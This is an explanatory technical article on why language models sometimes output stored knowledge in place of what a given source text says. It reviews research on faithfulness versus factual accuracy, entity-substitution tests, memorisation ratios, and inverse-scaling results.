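# Why language models replace what a text says with what they know, and how far prompts prevent it

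## What it means for a model to override a text

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes by continuing whatever text it receives. People use these models to summarise reports, rephrase drafts, extract details from records and answer questions about documents. The document should supply the content in all of these jobs, but sometimes the output contains what the model learned in training instead. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's text that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. When a user asks for a summary, the model describes a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, an era of ancient Chinese history. The summary is correct about Confucius but misreports the student's work, so a teacher who read only the summary would conclude that the student knew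 who Confucius was.

The source text, or context, is the document in the prompt. Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without a source text. Research papers usually call it parametric knowledge or memory. Knowledge override happens when a model outputs its stored knowledge although the task called for what the source text says.

The stored knowledge is correct in the Confucius case, but it can also be out of date. Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*). In early testing, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could not get the model to accept that the year was 2025. When he supplied news articles and images of that year's events, the model replied that they were fabricated. It "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", he wrote in a post quoted in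 The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes the error to training data that ran only through 2024 and to the initial lack of an internet connection. The model accepted the date once it was connected.

This is a looser case than the student's essay, because Karpathy was arguing with the model about the world rather than asking it to summarize the articles. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter post about the same model, describes a closer case. The writer asked for edits to a non-fiction piece on recent AI news, and in its written reasoning the model settled on treating the piece as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Such doubts do not always affect the answer. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, describes several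 answers for which the model dismissed real search results as satire or simulation in its reasoning, but reports that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. Those reasonable answers do not count as override, which is a property of the output.

Not every outdated answer is an override. When US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told *Wired* within hours that it had not happened. Nobody had given it a document, so it had no text to override. Columbia University's Tow Center asked again two days later and got a correct answer drawn from a web search, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) blames inconsistent decisions about when to search as well as old training data. Coleman's complaint on Microsoft's Learn site, *Copilot giving repeated false information about US* (2026), reports something closer to an override. Copilot kept calling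 the capture fake news after Coleman had supplied links and screenshots of news stories. That is one user's account, though, and a link is only source text if the assistant opened it.

### Two sources for one word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then selects one. (Many experiments always take the most probable token, a rule known as greedy decoding.) Two things determine the probabilities:

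$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far};\ \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. The text so far is the prompt, including any source text, plus whatever the model has already written.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The researchers altered the accompanying passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. The passage raises the probability of "Taiwan", but the model's weights, trained on text about the real war, raise the probability of "Germany". In the paper's illustration, the model answers "Germany".

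Both influences end up in a single set of probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Taiwan" gets 0.55 and "Germany" 0.40. Greedy decoding gives "Taiwan". If a slightly different wording of the request changed the figures to 0.45 and 0.50, the same model with the same passage would give "Germany", and nothing in the answer would show where the word came from. Longpre and colleagues call the respective roles of the two sources "ambiguous and opaque".

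A prompt also can't switch off the model's stored knowledge, because the same weights that link the First World War to Germany hold the grammar and vocabulary the model needs to read the passage. At best, a request to use only the given text changes how much that knowledge affects the answer.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

An output is faithful if it agrees with the source text, whether or not the text is true, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world, whatever the text says. For a single detail, such as the nationality of Confucius, let $s$ be the value in the source, $w$ the value in the world and $o$ the value in the output. The output is faithful if $o = s$ and accurate if $o = w$.

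When the source is right, $s = w$, and any output meets both standards or fails both. When the source is wrong, $s \neq w$, and no single value can meet both. Li and colleagues lay out the possibilities as a grid:

| | Output true | Output false |
|---|---|---|
| **Source true** | Faithful and accurate | Unfaithful and inaccurate |
| **Source false** | Accurate but unfaithful: the Chinese Confucius | Faithful but inaccurate if it repeats the source's error; neither if it makes a new one |

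Model output that departs from its source or from the facts is usually called hallucination. Most research on it concerns the upper right cell, where a model turns a true source into a false statement. Li and colleagues study the lower left cell, which they call "harmful factuality", and measure how often models make this error when they summarise, rephrase or answer questions. Knowledge override can produce either error. If the stored knowledge is right and the text is wrong, the output is true but misreports the text. If the text is right and the stored knowledge is out of date, as with Gemini 3 and the year, the output is both false and unfaithful.

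Most everyday use falls in the upper left cell. These cases reveal little about how a model works, because a correct summary of a correct text could come from reading, stored knowledge or any mixture of the two.

### When override is a fault

Whether a user should mind an override depends on what they asked for. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the document says, including its mistakes. If a witness statement puts a meeting on a Sunday but it took place on a Tuesday, the lawyer needs to see "Sunday", because the discrepancy may be the most important thing in the file. Li and colleagues make the same argument for law, medicine and scientific research, where people can't analyse an error that a model has already removed. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that a program extracting information from clinical notes should likewise preserve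 the symptoms a patient reported, even where they conflict with medical knowledge.

Answers from retrieved documents are harder to judge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. This lets an assistant use material newer than its training data or never included in it.

The person asking usually wants the truth, and the documents are a means to it. If a retrieved page contains an error and the model corrects it, the user may be better off. But the answer is then based on something other than the page that supposedly supports it, and a reader who checks the page will find a different claim. The correction also helps only when the model's stored knowledge is better than the document, and people often use retrieval because they expect the document to be better.

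For other requests, the user wants the model's own knowledge. Someone who pastes in an article and asks whether it is true would get nothing useful if the model just repeated it. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) builds this difference into its tests by using the same conflicting passages for several tasks. One task is to copy out the sentence that answers a question, which takes no outside knowledge. Another is to answer from the passage alone, even where it contradicts what the model learned. A third is to answer from stored knowledge, with the passage there only as a distraction, and a fourth is to set out both views. An output that counts as an error in one task can be correct in another, so a count of how often a model departs from its text is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was asked to do.

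### Silent correction and open disagreement

When there is good reason to doubt a text, a model can report what the text says and point out the apparent error. A summary for a teacher could report that the student describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, then note that Confucius was Chinese and lived many centuries earlier.

Zahraei and colleagues call a model faithful if it follows its input or explicitly states when it does not. Their scale of eight behaviours has two acceptable ones: reporting the claim unmodified, and reporting it with a separate, explicit disclaimer. The other six are failures, though some are easier for a reader to notice than others. A refusal to summarise is obvious. Recasting the source as satire or fiction, or giving part of the summary and then a "however" with a correction, at least shows that the model has changed something. Inserting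 a word like "debunked" is worse, since the reader may take the judgement for the source's own. Weakening "confirmed" to "claims" is also worse, because it keeps the subject of the sentence but makes the source seem less sure. The most extreme failure is what the paper calls silent inversion, where the summary reverses the claim without any signal and the reader believes that the source said the opposite.

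The distinction between a disclaimer and a "however" depends on whether the source's claim appears in full before the model's objection. If it does, the reader can ignore the objection and still have the document's content.

### Measuring override by substitution

When a text is true, a model's correct answer could come from the text or from memory, so researchers deliberately make the text false. Longpre and colleagues built an automated question-answering test that does this through entity substitution. They take a question and a passage that contains its answer, replace every mention of the answer with another name, place, date, number or organisation, and ask the question again. If they have changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout, an answer of "Taiwan" follows the text and "Germany" follows the model's stored knowledge. They put any other answer in a third group.

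The memorisation ratio condenses the outcome into one number:

$$M = \frac{\text{original answers}}{\text{original answers} + \text{substituted answers}}$$

A value of 0 means that the model followed the text every time it gave one of the two answers, and a value of 1 means that it never did. For example, if the model gives the original answer 18 times, the substituted answer 54 times and something else 28 times in a hypothetical test of 100 questions, then $M = 18/(18+54) = 0.25$.

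The ratio can mislead because it leaves out the 28 other answers. A second model with 5 original answers, 15 substituted answers and 80 other answers also scores 0.25, although it followed the text in only 15 of 100 cases. The ratio should therefore be reported with the share of other answers.

Summaries add another difficulty because they can omit the altered detail or mention both versions. Li and colleagues sort outputs by whether they contain only the false name, only the true one, both, or neither. Some outputs with both names helpfully point out the error, while others confuse the two people, and a program that only searches for names can't distinguish these cases.

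The ratio also depends on whether the model knew the original fact, meaning it could state the fact without the passage. If it didn't, it has no stored answer to compete with the text, and following the text is easy. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 facts. On facts they know, both give the original answer half the time and the substituted one the other half. On facts they don't know, both always follow the text. Their ratios will still differ, because the larger model knows more of the 100 facts.

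| Invented example | Facts known | Original answers | Substituted answers | $M$, all questions | $M$, known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 40 | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Larger model | 80 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The larger model seems twice as prone to override the text, but the difference disappears once we check what each model knows. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes the same weakness in real data. Its questions with the lowest ratios, between 0 and 0.2, include some for which the model may never have known the original answer, and the ratio can't distinguish these from questions where the model knew the answer but followed the text.

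Researchers differ in how strictly they check whether a model already knows a fact. Longpre and colleagues keep only the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage. This removes questions the model couldn't handle at all, but a model can pass by reading the passage, without having stored the fact. Sun and colleagues test the stored knowledge itself. They count a fact as known only if the model gives the same answer to all of several differently worded prompts and rejects the competing answers. A single yes-or-no question would not be enough, because models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts. Even this filter doesn't remove that tendency entirely, and the researchers treat the facts that pass as a conservative lower bound on what the model knows.

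## Swapped names in question answering

Longpre and colleagues ran the swapped-name test on question-answering models that now count as small. Most were versions of T5, a Google language model, with 60 million to 11 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further on examples of a single task, which was to read a question and a passage and then write the answer. None of the models was a chat assistant that could follow an instruction to use only the passage.

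The questions came from two collections. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, with passages from Wikipedia, and NewsQA contains questions about news articles. During fine-tuning, a search program supplied one passage per question, which didn't always contain the answer. At test time, the researchers skipped the search and gave the model a passage that did contain the answer, either unchanged or with the answer replaced.

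The main version of the test replaced the original answer with another of the same type from the same collection. For example, in a passage about the gates of heaven, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaced Saint Peter as their guardian. Other versions used another name for the original answer (Simon Peter), an answer of a different type (the United Nations) or a person chosen for their level of fame.

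### Override and fine-tuning

The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the replacement in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer, which no longer appeared in the passage, in up to 20% of cases, and the model trained on NewsQA did so in up to 75%. Many answers were neither the replacement nor the original. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these from the main test and found that almost half did not appear in the passage. For example, the model gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "The Crazy Chicken" when the passage was intact. When "Chile" replaced that answer in the passage, the model wrote "the oiled bird".

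The memorisation ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in fine-tuning. It was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. Most of the competing knowledge therefore came from fine-tuning on the same kind of question, and little came from T5's earlier training on general text. This differs from pasting a report into an assistant, whose stored knowledge of the subject usually comes from general training.

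The search program's quality helps to explain this. A model can learn to copy the answer when the passage contains it, but otherwise it can get the training example right only by memorising the answer. A model trained on many passages that lack the answer learns to rely less on passages. Longpre and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning T5 on lower-ranked search results. The less often the passages contained the answer, the higher the memorisation ratio. Fine-tuning on passages that always contained the answer reduced the ratio.

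Larger models did worse. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest. Part of the increase may only reflect how many of the answers each model knew, which the researchers didn't check. The fame of the inserted name mattered too. T5 gave better-known replacements more often, though only on questions close to its fine-tuning data. (Later studies of recent models vary the fame of the original fact instead.)

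If fine-tuning had taught the models to ignore passages, it could also teach them to use them. Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the fine-tuning data, with the swapped-in name marked as the correct answer. The added examples came to about a quarter of the size of the original set. The table shows the memorisation ratio and how often the model was right when the passage was intact.

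| Questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Right on intact passages, before | Right on intact passages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the fine-tuning set | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, with familiar answers | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New, with new answers | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

Override almost vanished, and accuracy on intact passages rose everywhere except on the fine-tuning questions themselves, where memorised answers had been an advantage.

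### Fluent opposing passages

Longpre and colleagues had people grade samples of the swapped passages. The graders judged 84% of the same-type replacements grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages, and identified the intended answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals. The swapped passages were reasonably good by these measures, but a grammatical sentence can still fit poorly with the sentences around it.

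Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that this mismatch caused much of the override. They tested eight chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first asked each model questions without any passage and had it write a paragraph of background to support each answer. They kept a question only if the model gave the same answer after reading its own paragraph, which is a stricter check of stored knowledge than Longpre and colleagues used.

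They then used two methods to make passages that contradicted the model's answer. The first was the familiar swap, in which they replaced the answer in the model's own paragraph with a random name of the same type. In the second, they chose an opposing answer, which could be true if the model had been wrong, and had ChatGPT write a realistic paragraph supporting it. A separate program checked that the paragraph supported the opposing answer. In one false example, ChatGPT's paragraph said that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and gave it a royal palace, museums and a listing on the French government's website.

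Each model then saw one opposing passage and chose between its old answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". The models often kept their old answers when they saw swapped passages, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but mostly chose the passage's answer when they saw the newly written ones. The comparison used the same models and collection of questions for both kinds of passage, so the difference can't come from Longpre and colleagues having used older models.

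Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, says models followed the fluent passages about 96% of the time. Xie and colleagues show the single-passage results only as a chart, but they print figures for a close variant in which two passages contradicted the model's answer and none supported it. On PopQA, a collection of questions about facts such as who directed a film, ChatGPT followed the passages in 96.3% of the cases where it chose either answer. It kept its own answer in the other 3.7%, a share called the memorisation ratio. GPT-4's ratio was 8.9%, PaLM 2's was 15.8%, and the five open models were all below 5%. On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, ratios ran from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The 96% figure is therefore fair for ChatGPT on simple facts, but not for every model on every kind of question.

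When all the evidence was on one side, the prompt asked for an answer based on the given information "and your knowledge", so a model that kept its old answer was arguably doing what the prompt allowed. This makes it harder to call the old answers errors, but it doesn't explain the difference in results between the two kinds of passage, since the wording applied to both.

### The Super Bowl passage

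Xie and colleagues suggest that after a swap, the rest of the passage still points to the original answer. An example from *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen. The researchers used Longpre and colleagues' method to make false passages for testing different prompt wordings. One original passage said that Lady Gaga headlined the halftime show of Super Bowl LI, held in Houston on 5 February 2017, and performed songs that included newer material from her album *Joanne*. The researchers changed the headliner to "Bosco" and changed nothing else. When they asked who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered "Lady Gaga".

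Only one word in the passage supports "Bosco". The event, the date and the stadium all belong to a show that Lady Gaga gave, and *Joanne* is her album. In a model's training text about pop music, that title will have appeared mostly near her name, so it raises the probability of "Lady Gaga" just as the word "Bosco" raises the probability of "Bosco". This makes the two sources of an answer hard to separate, because the model's stored knowledge links *Joanne* to Lady Gaga but the passage supplies the title.

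If the passage said that Bosco performed songs from an invented album, one clue would be gone, but the question would still ask about Super Bowl 51, and a model that knows who performed there would still have a competing answer. A single wrong answer can't show how much the title *Joanne* contributed. To find out, one would have to ask the same question with and without the title in the passage.

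The same problem is more obvious in Xie and colleagues' own example. Their altered text calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument, so part of ChatGPT's answer, "Washington D.C.", was still in the text.

The explanation is plausible, and the comparison by Xie and colleagues supports it, but their newly written passages differ from the swapped ones in more than coherence. The paragraph about Néma repeats the false name several times, states the answer outright and cites an official source. A swapped paragraph has the false name only where the true one was. Xie and colleagues also found that supporting detail matters on its own, at least when two passages conflict. Given one paragraph supporting its own answer and one opposing it, ChatGPT chose the answer in the opposing paragraph 56.7% of the time, but only 18.8% of the time when they cut that paragraph down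 to a bare statement of its answer. Coherence, repetition and detail all changed together in the main comparison, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Xie and colleagues also found that when names had been swapped, the larger models in the Llama 2 and Vicuna families kept their old answers more often than the smaller ones. They suppose this is because larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text. Their check on stored knowledge makes it less likely that the larger models had just stored more of the facts. But the facts stored in a larger model may also be harder to override, which would produce the same result.

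### Many passages at once

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that leftover clues are not enough to cause override in every model that knows the original answer. They worked mainly with Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that can read up to 100 retrieved passages before it answers. They replaced the answer in every passage with a random name of the same type, much as Longpre and colleagues had done, so there should have been at least as many clues to the original as in that earlier work. The memorisation ratio was only 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

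One might put this down to the sheer number of passages that gave the false answer. But Chen and colleagues also varied the number of passages in fine-tuning separately from the number at test time. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Passages per question in fine-tuning | Passages at test time | Fine-tuning passages included the answer | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% |
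| 5 | 1 | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 83.1% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% |

A model fine-tuned on 100 passages per question had a low ratio even when given a single false passage at test time. The ratio seems to have depended on how often the passages had contained the answer during fine-tuning, which fits Longpre and colleagues' results with poorer search. Chen and colleagues also found that, with all 100 passages altered, the ratio was 4.1% for questions whose answers had come up in fine-tuning and 0.5% for the rest, so here too the stored answers came mostly from fine-tuning.

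Together with the 2021 retraining results, this limits how much of the override coherence can explain. Given the same kind of damaged passage, one model often overrode the text and another almost never did, depending on how each had learned to use passages. Leftover clues may well make a model favour its old answer, but training can make that effect negligible.

Stored knowledge had more effect when the passages disagreed. After Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time on Natural Questions and the replacement 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. These results suggest that a model can use stored knowledge to choose between conflicting passages. The original answers aren't strictly overrides, because half of the relevant passages still supported them.

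### Real documents and the old answer

In the swapped-name experiments, the text contradicted a correct answer that the model already knew. People who use retrieval usually expect the text to correct the model's mistakes, and Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models questions from six collections without any passage and kept the questions that the models got wrong. Then they asked those questions again with a real passage that contained the right answer. The passages were unedited, so they had none of the mismatches that a swap creates.

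The main models kept their old, wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the collection, but they still made many mistakes. On average, Llama2-7B switched to the correct answer in 77% of cases and to a different wrong answer in 21%, so most of its errors were new answers.

Coherence alone probably does not explain the low rates. Kortukov and colleagues chose questions that the models got wrong, so they probably also chose facts that the models knew poorly. A wrong guess about an obscure fact should be easier to override than a correct answer that appeared many times in training.

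When the models did keep their old answer, that answer often appeared in the passage. One passage described the halftime show of Super Bowl 50, which Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Asked for the main performer, a model that had first answered "Beyoncé" gave that answer again. The passage contained Llama2-7B's old answer in 32% to 88% of the questions where the model kept it, depending on the collection, compared with 5% to 28% of all questions. A test that replaces every mention of the original answer can't detect this kind of failure, because it removes that answer from the passage.

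A passage that names two performers is also harder to read, whatever the model had learned beforehand, so Kortukov and colleagues changed the passages. When they masked the old answer, models gave it slightly less often, by up to 1.8 percentage points. When they added the old answer after the passage under the words "Unrelated text", Llama2-7B gave it 12.5% of the time on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, the rate rose from 0.4% to 12.0%, and the share of correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%.

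The researchers take this as evidence of what they call parametric bias, in which a model's stored answer interferes with its reading. Part of the increase may be ordinary distraction, since the added name might have drawn some answers even if the model had never given it before. Either way, the effect is a problem for retrieval, because an updated document often mentions old facts, such as the previous chief executive or the old price. A model with outdated knowledge will then find its own answer in the text.

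### Invented facts as a control

When a model wrongly answers a question about a passage, it may have relied on what it already knew, or it may have misread the passage. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) separated these two causes by using facts that no model could know. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly and wrote three one-sentence texts for each. In one example, the true text said that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, and the contradictory text said that she fought for immigrants' rights. The third text said that the Zogloxians, an invented people, fought for women's rights, and the question was changed to ask about them.

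All the models did almost perfectly on the invented facts, so they could read sentences of this kind. On the contradicting sentences, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the expected ones. GPT-4 did as badly with one prompt, but the contradictions barely affected it with another, and they barely affected Llama 2 and Mixtral. Since the sentences were equally simple, the lower scores must come from the conflict with what the models had learned in training.

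However, few of those errors were overrides. On the plain statements, 93% of the errors were refusals and 7% gave the stored answer, as when a model answered "the euro" after reading that Germany's currency is now the Deutsche Mark. Because a memorisation ratio ignores refusals, it would make the conflict look almost harmless, even though the conflict had stopped the model from reporting what the text said.

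Stored knowledge had a stronger effect on sentences that were harder to interpret. Basmov and colleagues rewrote the statements with negation, "might", "unlikely" and "if", so that the correct response was to say that the text did not answer the question. Models that had handled the plain contradictions now gave different results depending on whether the sentence agreed with what they knew. A model told only that the Deutsche Mark *may* be Germany's currency might answer "the euro", which appears nowhere in the text. Each set had only 50 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern held across models from several companies.

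### What the older results still show

None of these rates is for a current model. Jeripity Venkata gave five newer models single false sentences about facts from PopQA, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick did so less often. A minority of the sentences it resisted were absurd, though coherent, including one that made an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE the father of the US politician Rand Paul.

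Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between Longpre's and Xie's teams to how coherent their passages were, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) likewise summarises Xie's study as showing that models depend strongly on coherently presented evidence. The 2026 experiment doesn't test this explanation. A single sentence naming the wrong director contains no album title, monument or other leftover clue, so near-perfect scores on it don't show how the same models would handle the Bosco passage. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges the gap and proposes giving the same models fluent and swapped passages about the same facts.

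The remaining lesson of the older studies is about measurement. Xie and colleagues got very different rates of override from the same models by changing how they wrote the opposing text. Tests with swapped names may overstate how often a model will override a well-written document, and tests with bare sentences may understate how often it will override one that still contains traces of the answer it remembers.

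## Copying errors and redefined symbols: tests in which larger models did worse

In two of the swapped-name experiments, larger models kept their stored answers more often than smaller ones. This is unusual because language models get better at most tasks as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest in 2022 to find tasks on which they get worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it drew 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes.

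The organisers ran the entries on series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, each in several sizes. The models ranged from about 13 million to 280 billion weights, and training them took from about $10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Most were trained only to predict text, without the further training that produces a chat assistant.

### Three tasks with a strong competing answer

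In three of the winning tasks, a simple request conflicts with something that models learn from ordinary text. In the first, Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly. One prompt shows two normal sentences with exact copies, then gives the sentence "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The copy of this sentence stops after "follow", and the test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "prios" and "priors" as the next word.

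In Memo Trap, the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". It chooses between "heavy" and the proverb's usual ending, "fonder". In Redefine, the model must give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462, so the right answer is 4 and the usual one is 3. A model passes an item in any of these tasks if it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Human checkers agreed with the official answers on every item they sampled.

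Small models usually copied the misspelled word, and larger ones failed more often. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with model size in most series. On Redefine, the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the series it scored at or below chance. GPT-4, whose results arrived after the contest, scored below chance on Memo Trap and lower than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues also show GPT-4 correcting a misspelling in a sentence it was supposed to repeat.

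These results suggest that larger models have learned the usual patterns more strongly and therefore rely less on the prompt. But a small model can also pass some of these items because it hasn't learned what would lead it to the wrong answer. One item in the style of Redefine asks for the first digit of "998+109" when read as text. The right answer is 9, while the sum, 1107, starts with 1. A model that can't add has no particular tendency to answer 1, and a model that never learned the proverb "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" has no tendency to prefer "fonder". This explanation fits the copying task less well, because there the small models had to get something right that the larger ones got wrong.

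### Trends that reverse at larger sizes

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tests on PaLM, a Google series that went up to 540 billion weights. Training the largest PaLM took about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance on four of the 11 tasks still got worse with size, and on one it improved throughout. On the other six it fell and then rose again, a pattern the researchers call U-shaped. These are PaLM's scores, in per cent, on the three tasks above:

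| Task | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with one solved item added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 69.1 |

Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as completing the proverb. On this view, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and the largest can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it fits Resisting Correction poorly, since the smallest PaLM did that task very well.

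The recovery was only partial. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM still did worse than small ones on both Resisting Correction and Memo Trap. The first step in the table also changes more than model size, because the smallest PaLM was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion.

Adding one solved item to the prompt made more difference than going from 62 to 540 billion parameters. The examples in the standard copying prompt contain no errors, so they don't show what to do with one. The added item does, and with it the largest PaLM copied almost perfectly. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have occurred because the prompt left unclear whether "repeat" includes the errors. With one solved item, Redefine scores also stayed between about 65% and 69% at every model size.

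Having the model write out its reasoning helped too. On Memo Trap, the largest PaLM scored 82.5% with a worked example that included the reasoning, compared with 65.9% when the same example gave only the answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues later gave the contest's tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and varied how long the models reasoned (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). On these three tasks, longer reasoning mostly left scores level or improved them. The exception was Memo Trap, where Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. The study compares amounts of reasoning, so it doesn't show whether larger reasoning models still do worse on these tasks.

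### Flipped labels

Google researchers also found a task on which larger models were better at going against what they had learned. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples of simple sorting tasks, such as marking reviews as positive or negative. They swapped the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". After 16 examples of each kind, the model had to label a new one. The models weren't told about the swap and had to work it out from the examples.

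Jerry Wei and colleagues scored answers against the true labels, so a model that perfectly followed the swapped labels in the examples would get 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its normal score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models stayed near or above 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override learned meanings.

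Their definition of "large" is a little circular. They count the biggest GPT-3 as small because it behaved like the small models, although it has 175 billion weights, far more than the 62-billion-weight PaLM. OpenAI also had not published the size of text-davinci-002. The PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same training data and method. Among them too, the drop in accuracy grew with size, and accuracy fell as low as 31%.

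Jerry Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on many tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning). No version of Flan-PaLM scored below chance with swapped labels. The 8-billion-parameter version was 9.6 percentage points better than plain PaLM at learning from examples with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning had made the model better at learning a new rule, but worse at learning one that contradicted the meaning of the labels.

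This fits the contest's copying task, where the decline with size was steeper in two post-trained series. But post-training does not always have this effect. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and that model followed the swap. The kind of training also matters. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored some of the lost ability, though none of those examples had flipped labels.

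### How both directions can hold

A larger model has usually learned more from its training text, and it is usually better at using its prompt. These two changes have opposite effects when the prompt and the training text disagree. For a choice between two answers, one can write this roughly as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer from the prompt})}{P(\text{stored answer})} = c - k$$

where $c$ is how strongly the prompt favours its answer and $k$ is how strongly the model's stored knowledge favours the other. If both grow with size, the result depends on which grows faster.

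Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has $c = 1$ and $k = 0$, so it gives the prompt's answer a probability of 73%. A medium-sized model with $c = 2$ and $k = 3$ gives it 27%, and a large one with $c = 5$ and $k = 4$ gives it 73% again. The trend is U-shaped even though both $c$ and $k$ rose at every step.

With flipped labels, a small model can't work out the rule from the examples, so $c$ starts near zero and can rise a lot as models get larger. Copying a word is so easy that the smallest PaLM already did it 92.6% of the time, so extra size could raise $c$ only a little and mainly increased $k$. A solved item in the prompt raises $c$ without changing what the model knows, which is consistent with PaLM's improved scores. None of these studies measured $c$ and $k$ separately, so this is an interpretation of their results. It implies that larger models follow the prompt less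 only on some tasks.

### Redefined words in newer models

A newer test with redefined words found the opposite of the Redefine trend. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave new meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them into English. For example, the word for "programmer" meant "apple". The models were GPT-5.5 and a smaller and a larger version from each of four open families.

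The models used the new meaning in 75.1% of translations and the familiar one in 19.0%. In all four families, the larger version used the new meaning more often. Rates ranged from 24.7% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Stored knowledge still had some effect. Models used the new meaning for 70.9% of common words and 79.0% of rare ones, and they used it less often when the sentence suited the old meaning, for example when it was about someone's job.

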